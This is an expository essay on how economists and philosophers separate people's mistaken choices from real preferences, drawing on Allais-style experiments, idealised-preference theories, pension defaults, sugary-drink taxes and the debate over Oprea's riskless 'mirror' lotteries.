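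The main objection is that people who start from different convictions may reach different conclusions. Another buyer might be surest that he may spend his money on suits. He would conclude from this that distance matters, even with a button to press. He and the woman would both be consistent, and each would think the other was mistaken.

Carlsmith's essay contains a harder case, an argument about which populations are better. Suppose a world contains ten people, each with a welfare of 100. We raise them to 101 and add 10,000 people with a welfare of 1, whose lives are just worth living. This seems an improvement, since everybody gains and nobody has a bad life. A world in which all 10,010 people have a welfare of 2 seems better still, since total welfare is higher (20,020 instead of 11,010) and everyone is equal. If "better than" is transitive, we have to prefer 10,010 barely happy people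 to ten very happy ones.

According to Carlsmith, some of his friends accept conclusions like this, though they say they wouldn't if they thought ethics was up to them. The blogger Scott Alexander would rather switch to different principles, or refuse to extend any principle that far. They all know the argument, so they must differ in what they are least willing to give up.

Carlsmith worries that if the right values are the ones we would hold at the end of such an inquiry, it could "veer in any old direction". On that view, someone who ended up wanting to maximise the number of bricks would be right to want that. It is also unclear what we could tell someone who doesn't mind being inconsistent, because the wish for consistency may be just one more preference, which she doesn't have.

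Disagreement between people is a smaller problem for separating one person's preferences from her biases than it is for ethics, because two people can want different things. It is more troubling if one person could settle on more than one set of preferences. A woman who thinks about the pond before the suit may conclude that her spending is a mistake, but if she had thought about the suit first, she might have put her feelings about distant children down to sentimentality. Which of her preferences count as biases would then depend on the order in which she considered them. Goetz made a similar point to wuwei, that a person's network of values has more than one stable arrangement.

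## Can people's own second thoughts show which choices are mistakes?

When Leonard Savage first saw Allais's two choices in the early 1950s, he answered as most people do. He then wrote the gambles out as a hundred numbered tickets, noticed that most of the tickets paid the same whichever option he took, and switched from the gamble with a 10% chance of winning to the one with an 11% chance. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) quotes Savage as saying that he "corrected an error" by reversing his preference. He accepts that a preference can't be wrong in one sense, but thinks it can be in a subtler one.

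Savage's change of mind suggests a way to separate biases from preferences without relying on an outsider's judgment. A disposition is a bias if the person would reject it after seeing the facts and thinking it through, and a preference if she would keep it. By this test, Savage's first answer was a mistake, but choosing the 10% gamble would not be a mistake for someone who still wanted it after studying the same tickets.

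### What a better-informed self would want

Several theories build on this idea, and they differ in what they improve about the person. In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed calling a desire rational if it survived repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. The economist John Harsanyi defined a person's "true preferences" as those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and was in a good state of mind for choosing. The philosopher Peter Railton asks what a fully and vividly informed version of the person, who makes no errors of reasoning, would want the actual person to want. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, a goal for an AI that covers all of humanity. The AI would work out what we would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more like the people we wish we were, and would act where these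 hypothetical wishes agreed.

In Railton's version, the better-informed self acts as an adviser because he may need different things from the actual person. In his example, a traveller who feels ill craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. An informed version of the traveller would want him to want clear fluids, whatever that version would like to drink himself.

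Harsanyi and Railton both require good reasoning, so, like Arneson, they need an account of errors before applying their tests. Brandt relies on facts and repetition instead, but repetition can create a bias as well as remove one. A woman who watches enough films of plane crashes may lose her wish to fly to her sister's wedding, even though she already knew the odds of a crash. Brandt could reply that she should picture the wedding just as vividly, but then we have to decide how often she should picture each.

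### Reading the arguments

Nobody can be fully informed, but experimenters can give people an argument and let them choose again. Slovic and Tversky did this in 1974 with choices like Allais's. They showed people written arguments for and against the independence axiom, and few of those who had broken it changed their answers. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues point out in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) that the study had only 29 people and no money at stake.

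In a second experiment, Slovic and Tversky had people read arguments for and against the axiom before choosing. People rated the argument against the axiom as more convincing, yet most then obeyed the axiom in the Allais problem. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) call these results puzzling in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*. People's ratings and choices support different conclusions about what they think on reflection.

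Conversation seems to have more effect than reading. In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon talked with business executives for about half an hour after they had made their choices and read arguments on both sides. Most of their choices fitted the principles of decision theory either at the start or after the talk. Later researchers worried that MacCrimmon had steered the executives without meaning to, and the executives may well have wanted to look sensible in front of an expert on decisions.

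Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, tested written arguments again, with 147 people and real money. They presented the case for Savage's sure-thing principle, which rules out the Allais choices much as the independence axiom does. People kept violating the principle, as they had in 1974.

In these studies, a wish to seem consistent could make people obey the axiom, so that their choices fit together, or stand by what they said ten minutes earlier. The people who kept their Allais choices after reading Savage's argument may have agreed with Allais, or they may just have disliked backing down.

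### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

To avoid lecturing anyone, Nielsen and Rehbeck first asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. Anyone who adopted a rule let it determine a choice for her, possibly for real money. For example, if she adopted transitivity and chose gamble A over B and B over C, the rule would select A over C for her.

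Everyone then made choices between gambles that people often get wrong. Afterwards the experimenters showed each person where her choices broke a rule she had adopted. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone.

On average, about 85% of people adopted each of the six standard rules. Some people might agree to any rule an experimenter offers, so the list also included the opposite of each one, such as one that picks C over A in the case above. Only about 10% adopted these opposite rules. But people who adopted a rule were no better at following it than people who hadn't, and three-quarters of those who adopted the independence axiom broke it at least once.

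People violated the standard rules 468 times. In 47% of these cases they changed their gambles to fit the rule, in 13% they dropped the rule, and in 37% they left the conflict alone. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that about half of the violations were mistaken choices, though that share is an average and differed greatly between rules. They also repeated the part of the study about independence with 500 people online.

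| Rule the person had adopted | Violations | Changed the gambles | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Opposite of independence | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

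In the remaining cases, people either changed their gambles but still broke the rule, or changed their gambles and also dropped the rule. The rule about irrelevant alternatives says that if you would pick A from A, B and C, you should also pick A when C isn't available. Erna broke this rule when she declined the last apple but would have taken it if an orange had also been available.

The last two rows are the best evidence that some people revised only to seem consistent. The opposite of independence says that if you prefer one gamble to another, you should reverse your preference once both are mixed with the same third gamble. It is hard to believe that anyone would want this after thinking it through, yet the online participants who had adopted this rule changed their choices to fit it 31% of the time, as often as others did for independence itself. They probably changed their choices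 because they saw that they had broken a rule they had agreed to. Some may have been confused, because people who adopted this rule also tended to do worse on comprehension questions.

Careful thinkers were no more inclined than others to accept the independence axiom. The online participants took a test of questions whose tempting first answer is wrong. Among those who had broken the axiom, 36% of people with below-average scores changed their gambles to fit it and 17% dropped it. Of those with above-average scores, 27% changed their gambles and 30% dropped the axiom. We would expect the opposite pattern if more careful reflection led people to accept independence.

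In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time. They found that people revised towards a standard rule significantly more often than towards its opposite for only two rules, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. They found a smaller effect in the same direction in a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. Their results for the other four rules are less informative because some of the comparisons involve very few cases. For example, people violated one of the opposite rules only seven times in the laboratory experiment. Bayle and colleagues suspect that people struggle to see how they have broken the more complicated rules, even when somebody points it out.

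### Breaking a rule on purpose

The people who left a conflict alone may have decided that the rule was wrong for that case, or they may have been tired. In one version of the experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck charged people a dollar for making a choice without the rule. These people left 33% of conflicts alone at their first chance to revise and 65% at their last. So many of them are unlikely to have developed a principled objection in the meantime.

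Herweg and colleagues thought the experiment had the opposite fault, because it made the standard rules look good by placing them next to absurd ones and gave no reason why a sensible person might break them. One of the choices in their own experiment illustrates a possible reason. The computer draws a number, and the columns give the chance of each result.

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
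|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles offer a 20% chance of €30. The first offers a 62% chance of at least €9, and the second only 58%. The first is therefore better by the rule of dominance, because it is at least as likely to reach any given sum and more likely to reach some. But someone who takes the first gamble may get nothing when the second would have paid €30, as the last column shows. Someone who takes the second can at worst get €9 when the first would have paid €30, or nothing when it would have paid €9. When Graham Loomes and colleagues offered this choice for smaller sums in 1992, 42% of people took the second gamble.

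In their experiment at the University of Bonn, Herweg and colleagues left out the absurd rules and described every gamble in enough detail for people to make such comparisons. They also let people reconsider all their choices, whether or not they had adopted the rule or broken it. The main analysis covers 237 people and four rules, counting each person's behaviour under each rule as one case. People did not violate the rule in 59% of cases, and about 16% of cases were ambiguous. The remaining quarter were violations that the researchers could clearly class as intentional or mistaken. Roughly 70% of these were intentional, meaning that people kept breaking the rule and did not adopt it in the end. The other 30% were mistakes, which people corrected by changing their gambles and accepting the rule.

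This design puts much less pressure on people to conform, but it probably overstates how many of them had considered the rule and rejected it. To change anything at the last stage, people had to click a button marked "Make Changes". Someone who had never adopted the rule and clicked through to the end therefore counts as having broken it on purpose, though she may simply not have acted, like the employee who never filled in her pension form.

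### Thinking again about retirement

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 students at Cornell University to imagine investing for their retirement. The students saw the same investments in seven formats. One screen, for example, showed an investment as two chance events in a row, and another gave the overall chance of each result. When a student's answers differed between two screens, the researchers showed both side by side and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices.

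Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students came back and repeated the whole process. Among them, the share of possible inconsistencies that occurred fell from 22% at the start to 8% at the end of the second session, and the share of possible circular rankings that occurred fell from 38% to 5%.

The survey also asked students to reconsider pairs of answers that already matched. They changed only 2% of these, compared with 46% of the pairs that didn't match, so being asked to reconsider rarely made them change their answers by itself. But students may still have changed mismatched answers to look consistent, since that motive would also lead them to leave matching answers alone.

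Comparing the two sessions is more useful, because students who were only making their answers consistent might have settled on different answers each time. Their first answers agreed across the sessions 68% of the time and their final answers 72%, a small move towards the same choices. Benjamin and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman had people make 25 risky choices twice and then revise some of them. Nobody mentioned a rule or pointed out a conflict, so pressure to obey a rule can't easily explain why a score for consistency with expected utility rose from 0.68 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect.

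Students broke one principle as often at the end of the procedure as at the start, in about 14% of possible cases. Under this principle, having turned down a safe investment earlier shouldn't affect later choices between the investments that remain. If students had revised their other answers only to please the experimenters, they should have revised these as well. Perhaps some of them really do care about what they could have had, like the man who turned down a certain million. Benjamin and colleagues tested one such explanation, that giving up a safe return makes people bolder, and found that about as many students became more cautious as became bolder.

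The students' reasons for revising their answers complicate the test we started with. In 46% of cases they said they had made a mistake at first, but in 38% they chose "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want." Benjamin and colleagues count both replies as support for the rule. But if the second reply is literally true, the student's preference changed, and a choice that expressed the old preference may not have been a mistake when the student made it.

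People who kept different answers said 57% of the time that the situations were different enough to justify them, and 25% of the time that some of the options were equally good to them. When students refused to rank a circular set of investments, the most common reason was that they didn't know what they preferred. In such cases there may be no settled preference for a bias to distort.

### Which second thoughts count?

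In all these experiments, the experimenters decided what people would reconsider, for how long and with which arguments. Anyone who defines a person's real preferences by her second thoughts has to say which way of reconsidering gives the right answer.

The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could take in every fact. To compare two lives properly, a person would have to know what each is like from the inside, and one experience can rule out another. A woman who has lived in a big city can't then find out what it is like to spend her life in a remote village without knowing anything else. Even if she could forget each life before trying the next and then remember them all at once, we would have little idea how she would react or why we should trust her.

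Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that people always take in information from a point of view shaped by their character and concerns. Learning enough would change both. The fully informed person might then be so different from the original one that it isn't clear why her wishes should settle what the original person wants.

Two fully informed versions of the same person may also disagree, because the order in which she learns things could matter, as it did with the suit and the pond. Carlsmith, who is drawn to the idealising view but has come to doubt its authority, gives the example of a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no false claims or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She would call the book corrupting now, but would call it enlightening once she had read it. If her real preferences are those she would have after reading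 everything, she is wrong to care about other people. Letting her skip this book avoids that conclusion, but then somebody has to decide which books she can skip.

If we let her choose the procedure herself, she may be as torn about procedures as she is about her pension, and she may choose badly, for instance by asking a charismatic preacher to settle everything. If we object that she would reject the preacher after more thought, we are judging her procedure by another one that she hasn't chosen. Asking whether she would approve of the procedure afterwards doesn't help, since a successful brainwashing would pass that test.

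More thinking isn't always better. According to research that Benjamin and colleagues review, people do better at ordinary classroom maths problems when they explain their reasoning, but they can do worse at puzzles that need sudden insight and at decisions that depend on feelings. For example, a woman choosing a picture for her bedroom may choose worse if she first writes an essay about it. But to call her choice worse, we need a standard other than her own view after the most reflection.

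### Mistakes that any second look would find

These objections count most strongly against the claim that reflection would give each of us one complete set of true preferences, but the test can be useful even if that claim is false.

Some second thoughts leave a person's aim unchanged and show that the choice doesn't serve it. Suppose a man pours himself a glass of petrol, thinking it is gin. He will put it down whether he learns the truth from the label, the smell or a friend, and whether he is calm or furious when he learns it. The altruist would put it down before reading the novel, and would still do so if she became an egoist after reading it. An employee who kept the default pension because she took it for expert advice will want to reconsider it when she hears that somebody in payroll picked a round number. A student who misjudged an investment because he multiplied two probabilities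 wrongly will correct the calculation.

We can therefore call a disposition a bias if the person would disown it under every reasonable procedure, and a preference if she would keep it under all of them. The procedures can give different results in many other cases and still give the same result for the petrol. Carlsmith similarly notes that his possible selves might end up with very different values, but that hardly any of them would devote their lives to eating bricks. Yudkowsky relies on the same hope when he proposes that the AI act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree.

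Somebody has to decide which procedures are reasonable, and that decision is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong describes. But it requires less agreement than a full list of biases would. In the petrol example, we only need to exclude procedures such as hypnosis and blows to the head, and people who disagree about birds or prisons can usually agree on that.

These clear cases are probably fewer than defenders of expected utility would like. They include arithmetic slips and false beliefs about what is in the glass. Circular preferences are less certain. The Cornell students gave up most of theirs, but Herweg and colleagues found significantly more intentional violations of transitivity than mistaken ones. The Allais choices don't seem to be clear cases, because Savage changed his answer on reflection but Allais defended his for decades.

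## How do economists separate mistakes from preferences?

A government that taxes sugary drinks for the good of the people who drink them has to judge how much of that consumption is a mistake. A firm with a pension plan has to decide whether to enroll employees who never fill in the form. Neither can wait for agreement about Allais's gambles, because leaving the drinks untaxed or the employees out of the plan is also a decision.

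*Sin Taxes* (Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky, 2023) describes internalities as one of the main subjects of behavioural welfare economics. Internalities are harms people may do to themselves through inattention, false beliefs or lapses of self-control. If a woman drinks a cola every day and has no cause to regret it, a tax meant to correct her just makes her pay more for something she wants. But if she would drink half as much knowing the facts, the same tax may do her good.

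Economists usually start with everything a person chooses, discard the choices they have reason to distrust, and treat the rest as evidence of what she values, according to *When Are Decisions Improvable* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026). Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an economist can't work out which choices to distrust from her behaviour alone, so each method relies on a normative assumption.

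### Choices that hold in every setting

We can begin without discarding any choices as mistakes. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) rank option x above option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available.

Suppose a firm lets its staff pay 0%, 3%, 6% or 10% of their salary into a pension, and we know what one employee would do under each default. She keeps a default of 3%, 6% or 10%, but if the default is 0%, she fills in the form to switch to 3%. She never picks 0% when the other rates are available, so all three rank above it. But she picks each of those three under some default when the other two are available, so none of them ranks above another. We learn that she should be paying something, but not how much. If she had once kept a 0% default during a busy week, we couldn't rank the other rates above 0% either.

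The relation works better when choices are circular. Suppose the stamp collector picks A over B, B over C and C over A, but picks A when she can have any of the three. She never picks B when A is available, so A ranks above B. She never picks C when B is available, so B ranks above C. But C doesn't rank above A, because she picked A from all three, so the ranking isn't circular. Bernheim and Rangel show that under weak assumptions their relation is never circular. They also show that any criterion that ranks more options than theirs must sometimes overrule a person's choices.

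The normative assumption is that every choice counts, whatever the circumstances. If a man once drinks petrol from a gin bottle while there is real gin on the shelf, gin doesn't rank above petrol for him. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the relation can leave many options unranked, and suggest refining it by discarding choices when there is a principled reason to do so. A mislabelled bottle seems a good enough reason. A tempting display or a convenient default is a harder case. The more choices we discard, the more options the relation can rank, and the more it depends on our view of what counts as an error.

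Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, propose using data on many people to infer preferences from the choices of those whom the default doesn't sway. Suppose 40% of new staff join a pension plan when they have to sign up, and 90% are in it when they have to opt out. If the two groups of staff are alike, and nobody joins only when joining takes effort, then 40% would be in the plan under either rule and 10% would be in it under neither. The other 50% go along with the default. Among the half who choose consistently, four in five want to be in the plan.

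This assumes that people who make the same choice under both defaults are choosing what they prefer. That seems reasonable, although someone who stays out of the fund because of a false rumour about it would also make the same choice under both.

We know much less about the other half of the staff, who follow the default. The share of all staff who want to be in the plan could be anywhere from 40%, if none of this half do, to 90%, if all of them do. Assuming that they resemble their consistent colleagues gives 80%, but people who follow a default may differ from those who don't. In one of Goldin and Reck's models, a person makes an active choice only if she expects to gain enough from it to justify the trouble. The people who follow the default therefore expect to gain little by choosing for themselves, so it may not matter much which default they get. But an employee who badly underestimates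 how much she would gain by filling out the form would also follow the default, and for her it could matter a great deal.

### Drinking like a dietitian

Economists can also look for people who are well informed, rather than people who are consistent. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019), in *Regressive Sin Taxes, With an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax*, combined American households' purchase records with a survey of the same households. The survey tested people's knowledge of nutrition and asked whether they drank sugary drinks more often than they should. By comparing otherwise similar households, the researchers estimated that the average household would buy roughly a third fewer sugary drinks if its members knew as much as dietitians and had no trouble with self-control.

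They concluded that the best federal tax would be between 1 and 2.1 cents per ounce, or about 12 to 25 cents on an ordinary can. This range also accounts for the costs that consumers impose on others and the effect on poorer households. A tax on sugary drinks takes a larger share of a poor family's income, which is the usual objection to it, but poorer people also gain more from being corrected if they make larger mistakes or respond more to the price. A government that cares more about the poor may therefore want a higher tax. A single city should charge up to 60% less than the federal rate, because its residents can shop across the border.

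The comparison could mislead us if people who know a lot about nutrition have different tastes. Perhaps people who never liked cola are more likely to become dietitians. Suppose a household buys 30 cans a month, while a similar household with a dietitian's knowledge buys 20, and each cent of tax per ounce reduces purchases by five cans. If the whole gap of ten cans is a mistake, a tax of 2 cents corrects it. If half the gap is a difference in taste, 1 cent is enough, and the second cent deprives the household of five cans it has good reason to buy.

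Allcott and colleagues tried to deal with this by asking people how much they liked the taste of such drinks, leaving health aside, and how important staying healthy was to them. They then compared people who gave similar answers. They still had to make the normative assumption that, among people with the same stated tastes, any difference in consumption associated with knowledge or self-control is a mistake. We can't check this by asking more questions about taste, because the survey may always miss some difference. For example, two people may both say they like cola "a lot" when one craves it and the other merely enjoys it.

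Claims that people lack knowledge also need a different defence from claims that they lack self-control. Bernheim and colleagues discuss the claim that people drink too much sugar because they give their health "too little weight". We could support it by showing that they forget about their health when they choose, that they have false beliefs about the risks, or that they don't understand what diabetes would do to their lives. All of these are failures to understand the choice. But if a man knows every consequence and still thinks the drinks are worth it, no further fact would prove him wrong.

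This supports using the nutrition test, because a person who learns that a drink contains more sugar than she thought has discovered an error by her own standards. It gives less support to using the self-control question, because someone who says she drinks more than she should may already understand the risk of diabetes. To count her extra cans as mistakes, we have to give more weight to what she says than to what she does, as we would with a smoker who says he wants to quit. She may also say it only because she thinks she ought to, in which case the tax would impose someone else's opinion of her diet.

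### Risk attitudes where there is no risk

Another way to test whether people really have a preference is to remove what they supposedly prefer and see whether their behaviour changes. Oprea (2024) did this with attitudes to risk in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*.

Participants saw descriptions of 100 boxes, for example 90 that held $25 and 10 that were empty, and said how much the whole set was worth to them. In the lottery version, a computer would open one box at random and pay out what was inside. In the version Oprea calls a mirror, the computer would add up the contents of all the boxes and divide by 100, so this set would pay $22.50 for certain. Anyone who would accept $18 instead of the mirror gives up $4.50, whatever her attitude to risk.

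People valued the lotteries much as prospect theory predicts. They valued a small chance of winning $25 at more than its average payout and a large chance at less, did the reverse with losses, and gave losses more weight than gains. But the same people valued the mirrors in much the same way, even though the mirrors involved no chance. By Oprea's measure, the pattern for small and large chances was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and the extra weight on losses was about 80% as strong. In the main experiment, which had 184 participants, 59% showed the pattern at least as strongly in the mirrors as in the lotteries. People who misjudged the mirrors more also tended to value the lotteries further from their average payouts, with a correlation of 0.62.

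Oprea concludes that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a mistake people make because the options are complicated to value. If so, economists shouldn't take these apparent attitudes into account when they judge whether a policy leaves people better off. An economist who used Buchak's theory to infer a person's risk function from their choices might mostly be measuring that person's trouble calculating averages.

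The normative assumption here is that if a pattern is an error in one task, it is also an error in a similar task. But people can give the same answers in two tasks for different reasons. Critics soon suggested that many people may never have understood that the mirrors were riskless.

In a working paper, Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data and found that 75% of participants had got at least one comprehension question wrong (summarised in Wu 2025, *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*). The typical participant among the other 25% valued the mirrors correctly and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. In a post on the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn adds that 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25. In earlier experiments by other researchers, only about 3% did so.

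Careless answers can produce the same pattern that prospect theory predicts. Suppose people value sets of 100 boxes by choosing an amount from $0 to $25. A fifth of them choose at random, giving an average of $12.50, and the rest choose the average payout per box. If ten boxes contain $25 and the others are empty, the average payout is $2.50, but the group's average answer is $4.50. If 90 boxes contain $25, the average payout is $22.50, but the group's average answer is $20.50. The group seems to overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones, even though nobody in it has that preference. Since the same people are probably careless on both the lottery and the mirror questions, this could also explain some of the correlation between answers to the two.

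Simonsohn prefers simple choices, such as $2.50 for certain or a 10% chance of $25, because random answers to them push the results towards an even split rather than towards the pattern prospect theory predicts. Using choices like these, Wu found that people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones with lotteries, but not with mirrors.

*Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* (Oprea, 2025) objects that the comprehension questions were meant to teach people the rules, and that people's error rate fell sharply as they went along. Even among those who made no errors, the average value placed on the mirrors departed from the correct one in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries remained. The critics had reported the median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. Oprea argues that the median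 hides a minority whose errors are mostly in one direction.

Both sides can be right about these figures. If slightly more than half of a group value a mirror correctly and most of the others err in the same direction, the median is correct but the average is not. To find out whether caution is a preference, though, we are most interested in the people who valued the mirrors correctly. Their arithmetic was good enough for the boxes, so if they are still cautious with the lotteries, difficulty with averages doesn't explain their caution. The critics' results suggest there are many such people.

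Later work has mostly weakened Oprea's case. *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, a summary posted in July 2025, reports a far higher rate of incoherent answers for mirrors, with 55% of people valuing 90 boxes of $25 below ten boxes. People whose answers were coherent came much closer to the correct values.

### Three ways of looking for the same mistake

Bernheim and colleagues ran the most thorough tests so far, with more than 4,000 people. In the risky tasks, people chose between a certain sum and a gamble that might pay $30. The certain sum was a dollar more than the gamble's average payout in half the tasks and a dollar less in the other half, so a person who cared only about averages would choose the certain sum 50% of the time. In the riskless tasks, the "gamble" always paid its average, and people had to work out which option was larger. The table shows how often they chose the certain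 sum, or its riskless counterpart.

| | With risk | Without risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 76% | 64% |
| People first wrote down what each option could pay | 74% | 55% |
| Display like Oprea's, with a reminder that there was no risk | 76% | 53% |

Under ordinary instructions, people seemed almost as cautious without risk as with it, which is roughly what Oprea found. Once they were clear about which tasks involved risk, the apparent caution nearly disappeared from the riskless tasks but stayed just as strong in the risky ones. People still picked the smaller payment in 27% of the riskless tasks in the last row, so the arithmetic hadn't become easy, but their errors no longer favoured the certain amount by much.

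The results were similar for a pattern related to the Allais choices. When the experimenters cut both options' chances of paying to a fifth of their original level, people became more willing to take the gamble, which violates the independence axiom. Under ordinary instructions, this shift was 17 percentage points with risk and 14 without it. When people first wrote down what the options could pay, the shift was 15 points with risk and only 6 without it.

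Bernheim and colleagues also looked for mistakes in the risky choices in two other ways. One was to discard the choices of people who had written down the wrong chances or payments, which assumes that a choice based on a misunderstanding is weak evidence of what the person wants. Discarding them made hardly any difference, because people who got everything right took the certain sum 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who didn't.

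The other method was to ask people how confident they were in each choice and treat doubt as a sign of error. This gave the opposite result to Oprea's. People took the certain sum in only 43% of the choices they felt unsure about, compared with 78% of the others. If doubt does indicate error, people's mistake is to take too much risk.

However, a lack of full confidence may not be a sign of error. In a follow-up, the researchers asked people why they weren't fully confident. For only 38% of the risky choices they asked about, the main reasons included one that suggested a better choice was possible, such as not having thought hard enough. Many people were unsure because they had taken a gamble and didn't know whether it would pay off.

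Checking what people understood is the safest of these methods, but it misses some mistakes. In the riskless tasks, where there was always a right answer, a quarter of the wrong choices came from people who had filled in everything correctly. Some of the caution in the risky tasks may therefore be an error that nobody has yet found a way to detect. A gamble takes more thought than comparing two fixed sums, and a person can know every probability and still use them poorly.

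### The rational agent inside

All this research assumes that we could see a person's preferences if we removed her mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, think this relies on a strange picture of human beings, in which everyone contains a rational agent with stable and consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that interferes with what the agent tries to do. On this view, economists who correct people's mistakes are trying to bypass the shell and satisfy the agent's preferences.

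In an example from Infante and colleagues, a cafeteria customer takes cake if the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit if the fruit is there. To decide which he really prefers, behavioural economists often appeal to his idealised preference. Infante and colleagues therefore imagine a customer with full information, unlimited intelligence and complete self-control, whom they call SuperReasoner, and ask why he should ignore the display. If the customer knows exactly how many calories are in the cake, he may still fancy whatever looks good at the moment. In that case he hasn't reasoned badly, and better reasoning won't settle which he prefers.

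For the pension plan, the objection is that the half who follow the default may have no underlying preference about pensions for Goldin and Reck to recover. The objection is weaker against the nutrition test, because a woman can be wrong about how much sugar she drinks even if her tastes are inconsistent. But to set a tax, we also have to know how much she would drink if she knew the truth, and if that amount varies with the shop's layout, no single number of cans is right.

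The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended the idea of correcting preferences in a comment on a paper by Infante and colleagues. In their reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), they acknowledge that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they were attacking. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends correcting preferences without assuming that people have a rational inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how well a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. For example, an employee may intend to raise her pension contributions, believe that she must fill in a form to do so, and not intend to fill it in. We can say that these attitudes conflict without assuming that she has an inner agent.

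This seems a good answer to the charge of bad psychology, but it leaves open how to resolve the conflict. The employee could either fill in the form or give up the plan to save more. The answer also doesn't help with the cafeteria customer unless wanting cake at one counter conflicts with wanting fruit at another.

### Valuing opportunity instead

Sugden proposes instead that economists stop asking what people would prefer if they made no mistakes. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018) and earlier papers, he argues that people have an interest in being able to get whatever they might turn out to want, even if their wants are inconsistent. A person who can choose between cake and fruit has more opportunity than one who can have only fruit, and this is good for her even if she can't predict which she will take. Economists can then compare policies by the options they give people, without ranking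 those options. On this view, a competitive market is valuable because it lets people make any exchange that everyone involved is willing to make.

The four conditions in *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* help to show what Sugden gives up. If people's choices depend on how the options are displayed, we can't say both that their good is whatever they choose and that their good doesn't depend on the display. Economists who correct preferences keep the claim about the display and override some of the choices, while Sugden lets the choices stand and gives up that claim.

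Under this approach, a tax on sugary drinks reduces people's opportunities because they can buy less with their money. Sugden would still let the government give them information about sugar. But the approach offers little guidance about pension defaults. Whether the default contribution rate is 3% or 10%, an employee can switch to the other by filling in a form, so her options are nearly the same. The firm still has to choose a default, and it can hardly do that without some idea of what is good for the employees who will never fill in the form.

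Some people also want fewer options. A smoker who is trying to quit, for example, may ask friends to hide his cigarettes. Sugden doubts that such wishes are as common as behavioural economists suppose, and a smoker who has them can make the arrangement himself, though this helps less if he keeps asking for the cigarettes back.

Behavioural economists have several replies to the objection about the inner agent. One is Bernheim and Rangel's approach, which defines a person's welfare directly by her choices. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* defends it because it doesn't rely on assumptions about hidden aims that may be impossible to check. The approach avoids assuming an inner agent, but it leaves the employee's 3%, 6% and 10% unranked.

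Bernheim and colleagues go further, but say they are only looking for reasons to discard a choice. If a woman passes every test, they don't conclude that her choice was right or that she has a complete set of consistent preferences. They want strong evidence before anyone overrules a free choice, so they worry more about discarding good choices than about keeping some bad ones. Sugden could answer that they still assume a lot, because they define an improvable choice by what a planner who fully knew the person's aims would do, and they judge each option only by its consequences. If a customer's aims change with the position of the cake, she may have no definite aims for the planner to know.

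Some economists prefer the word "improvable" to "mistake" because a person who takes a sensible short cut isn't making a mistake, even if someone with more time could make a better choice for her. For example, if 1,000 employees sensibly skip the pension form to save effort, their firm can pay one person to do the reading for all of them and set a default rate that suits most of them better than an arbitrary one. The firm still has to find out what employees want from a pension, but it doesn't have to assume that any of them are biased.
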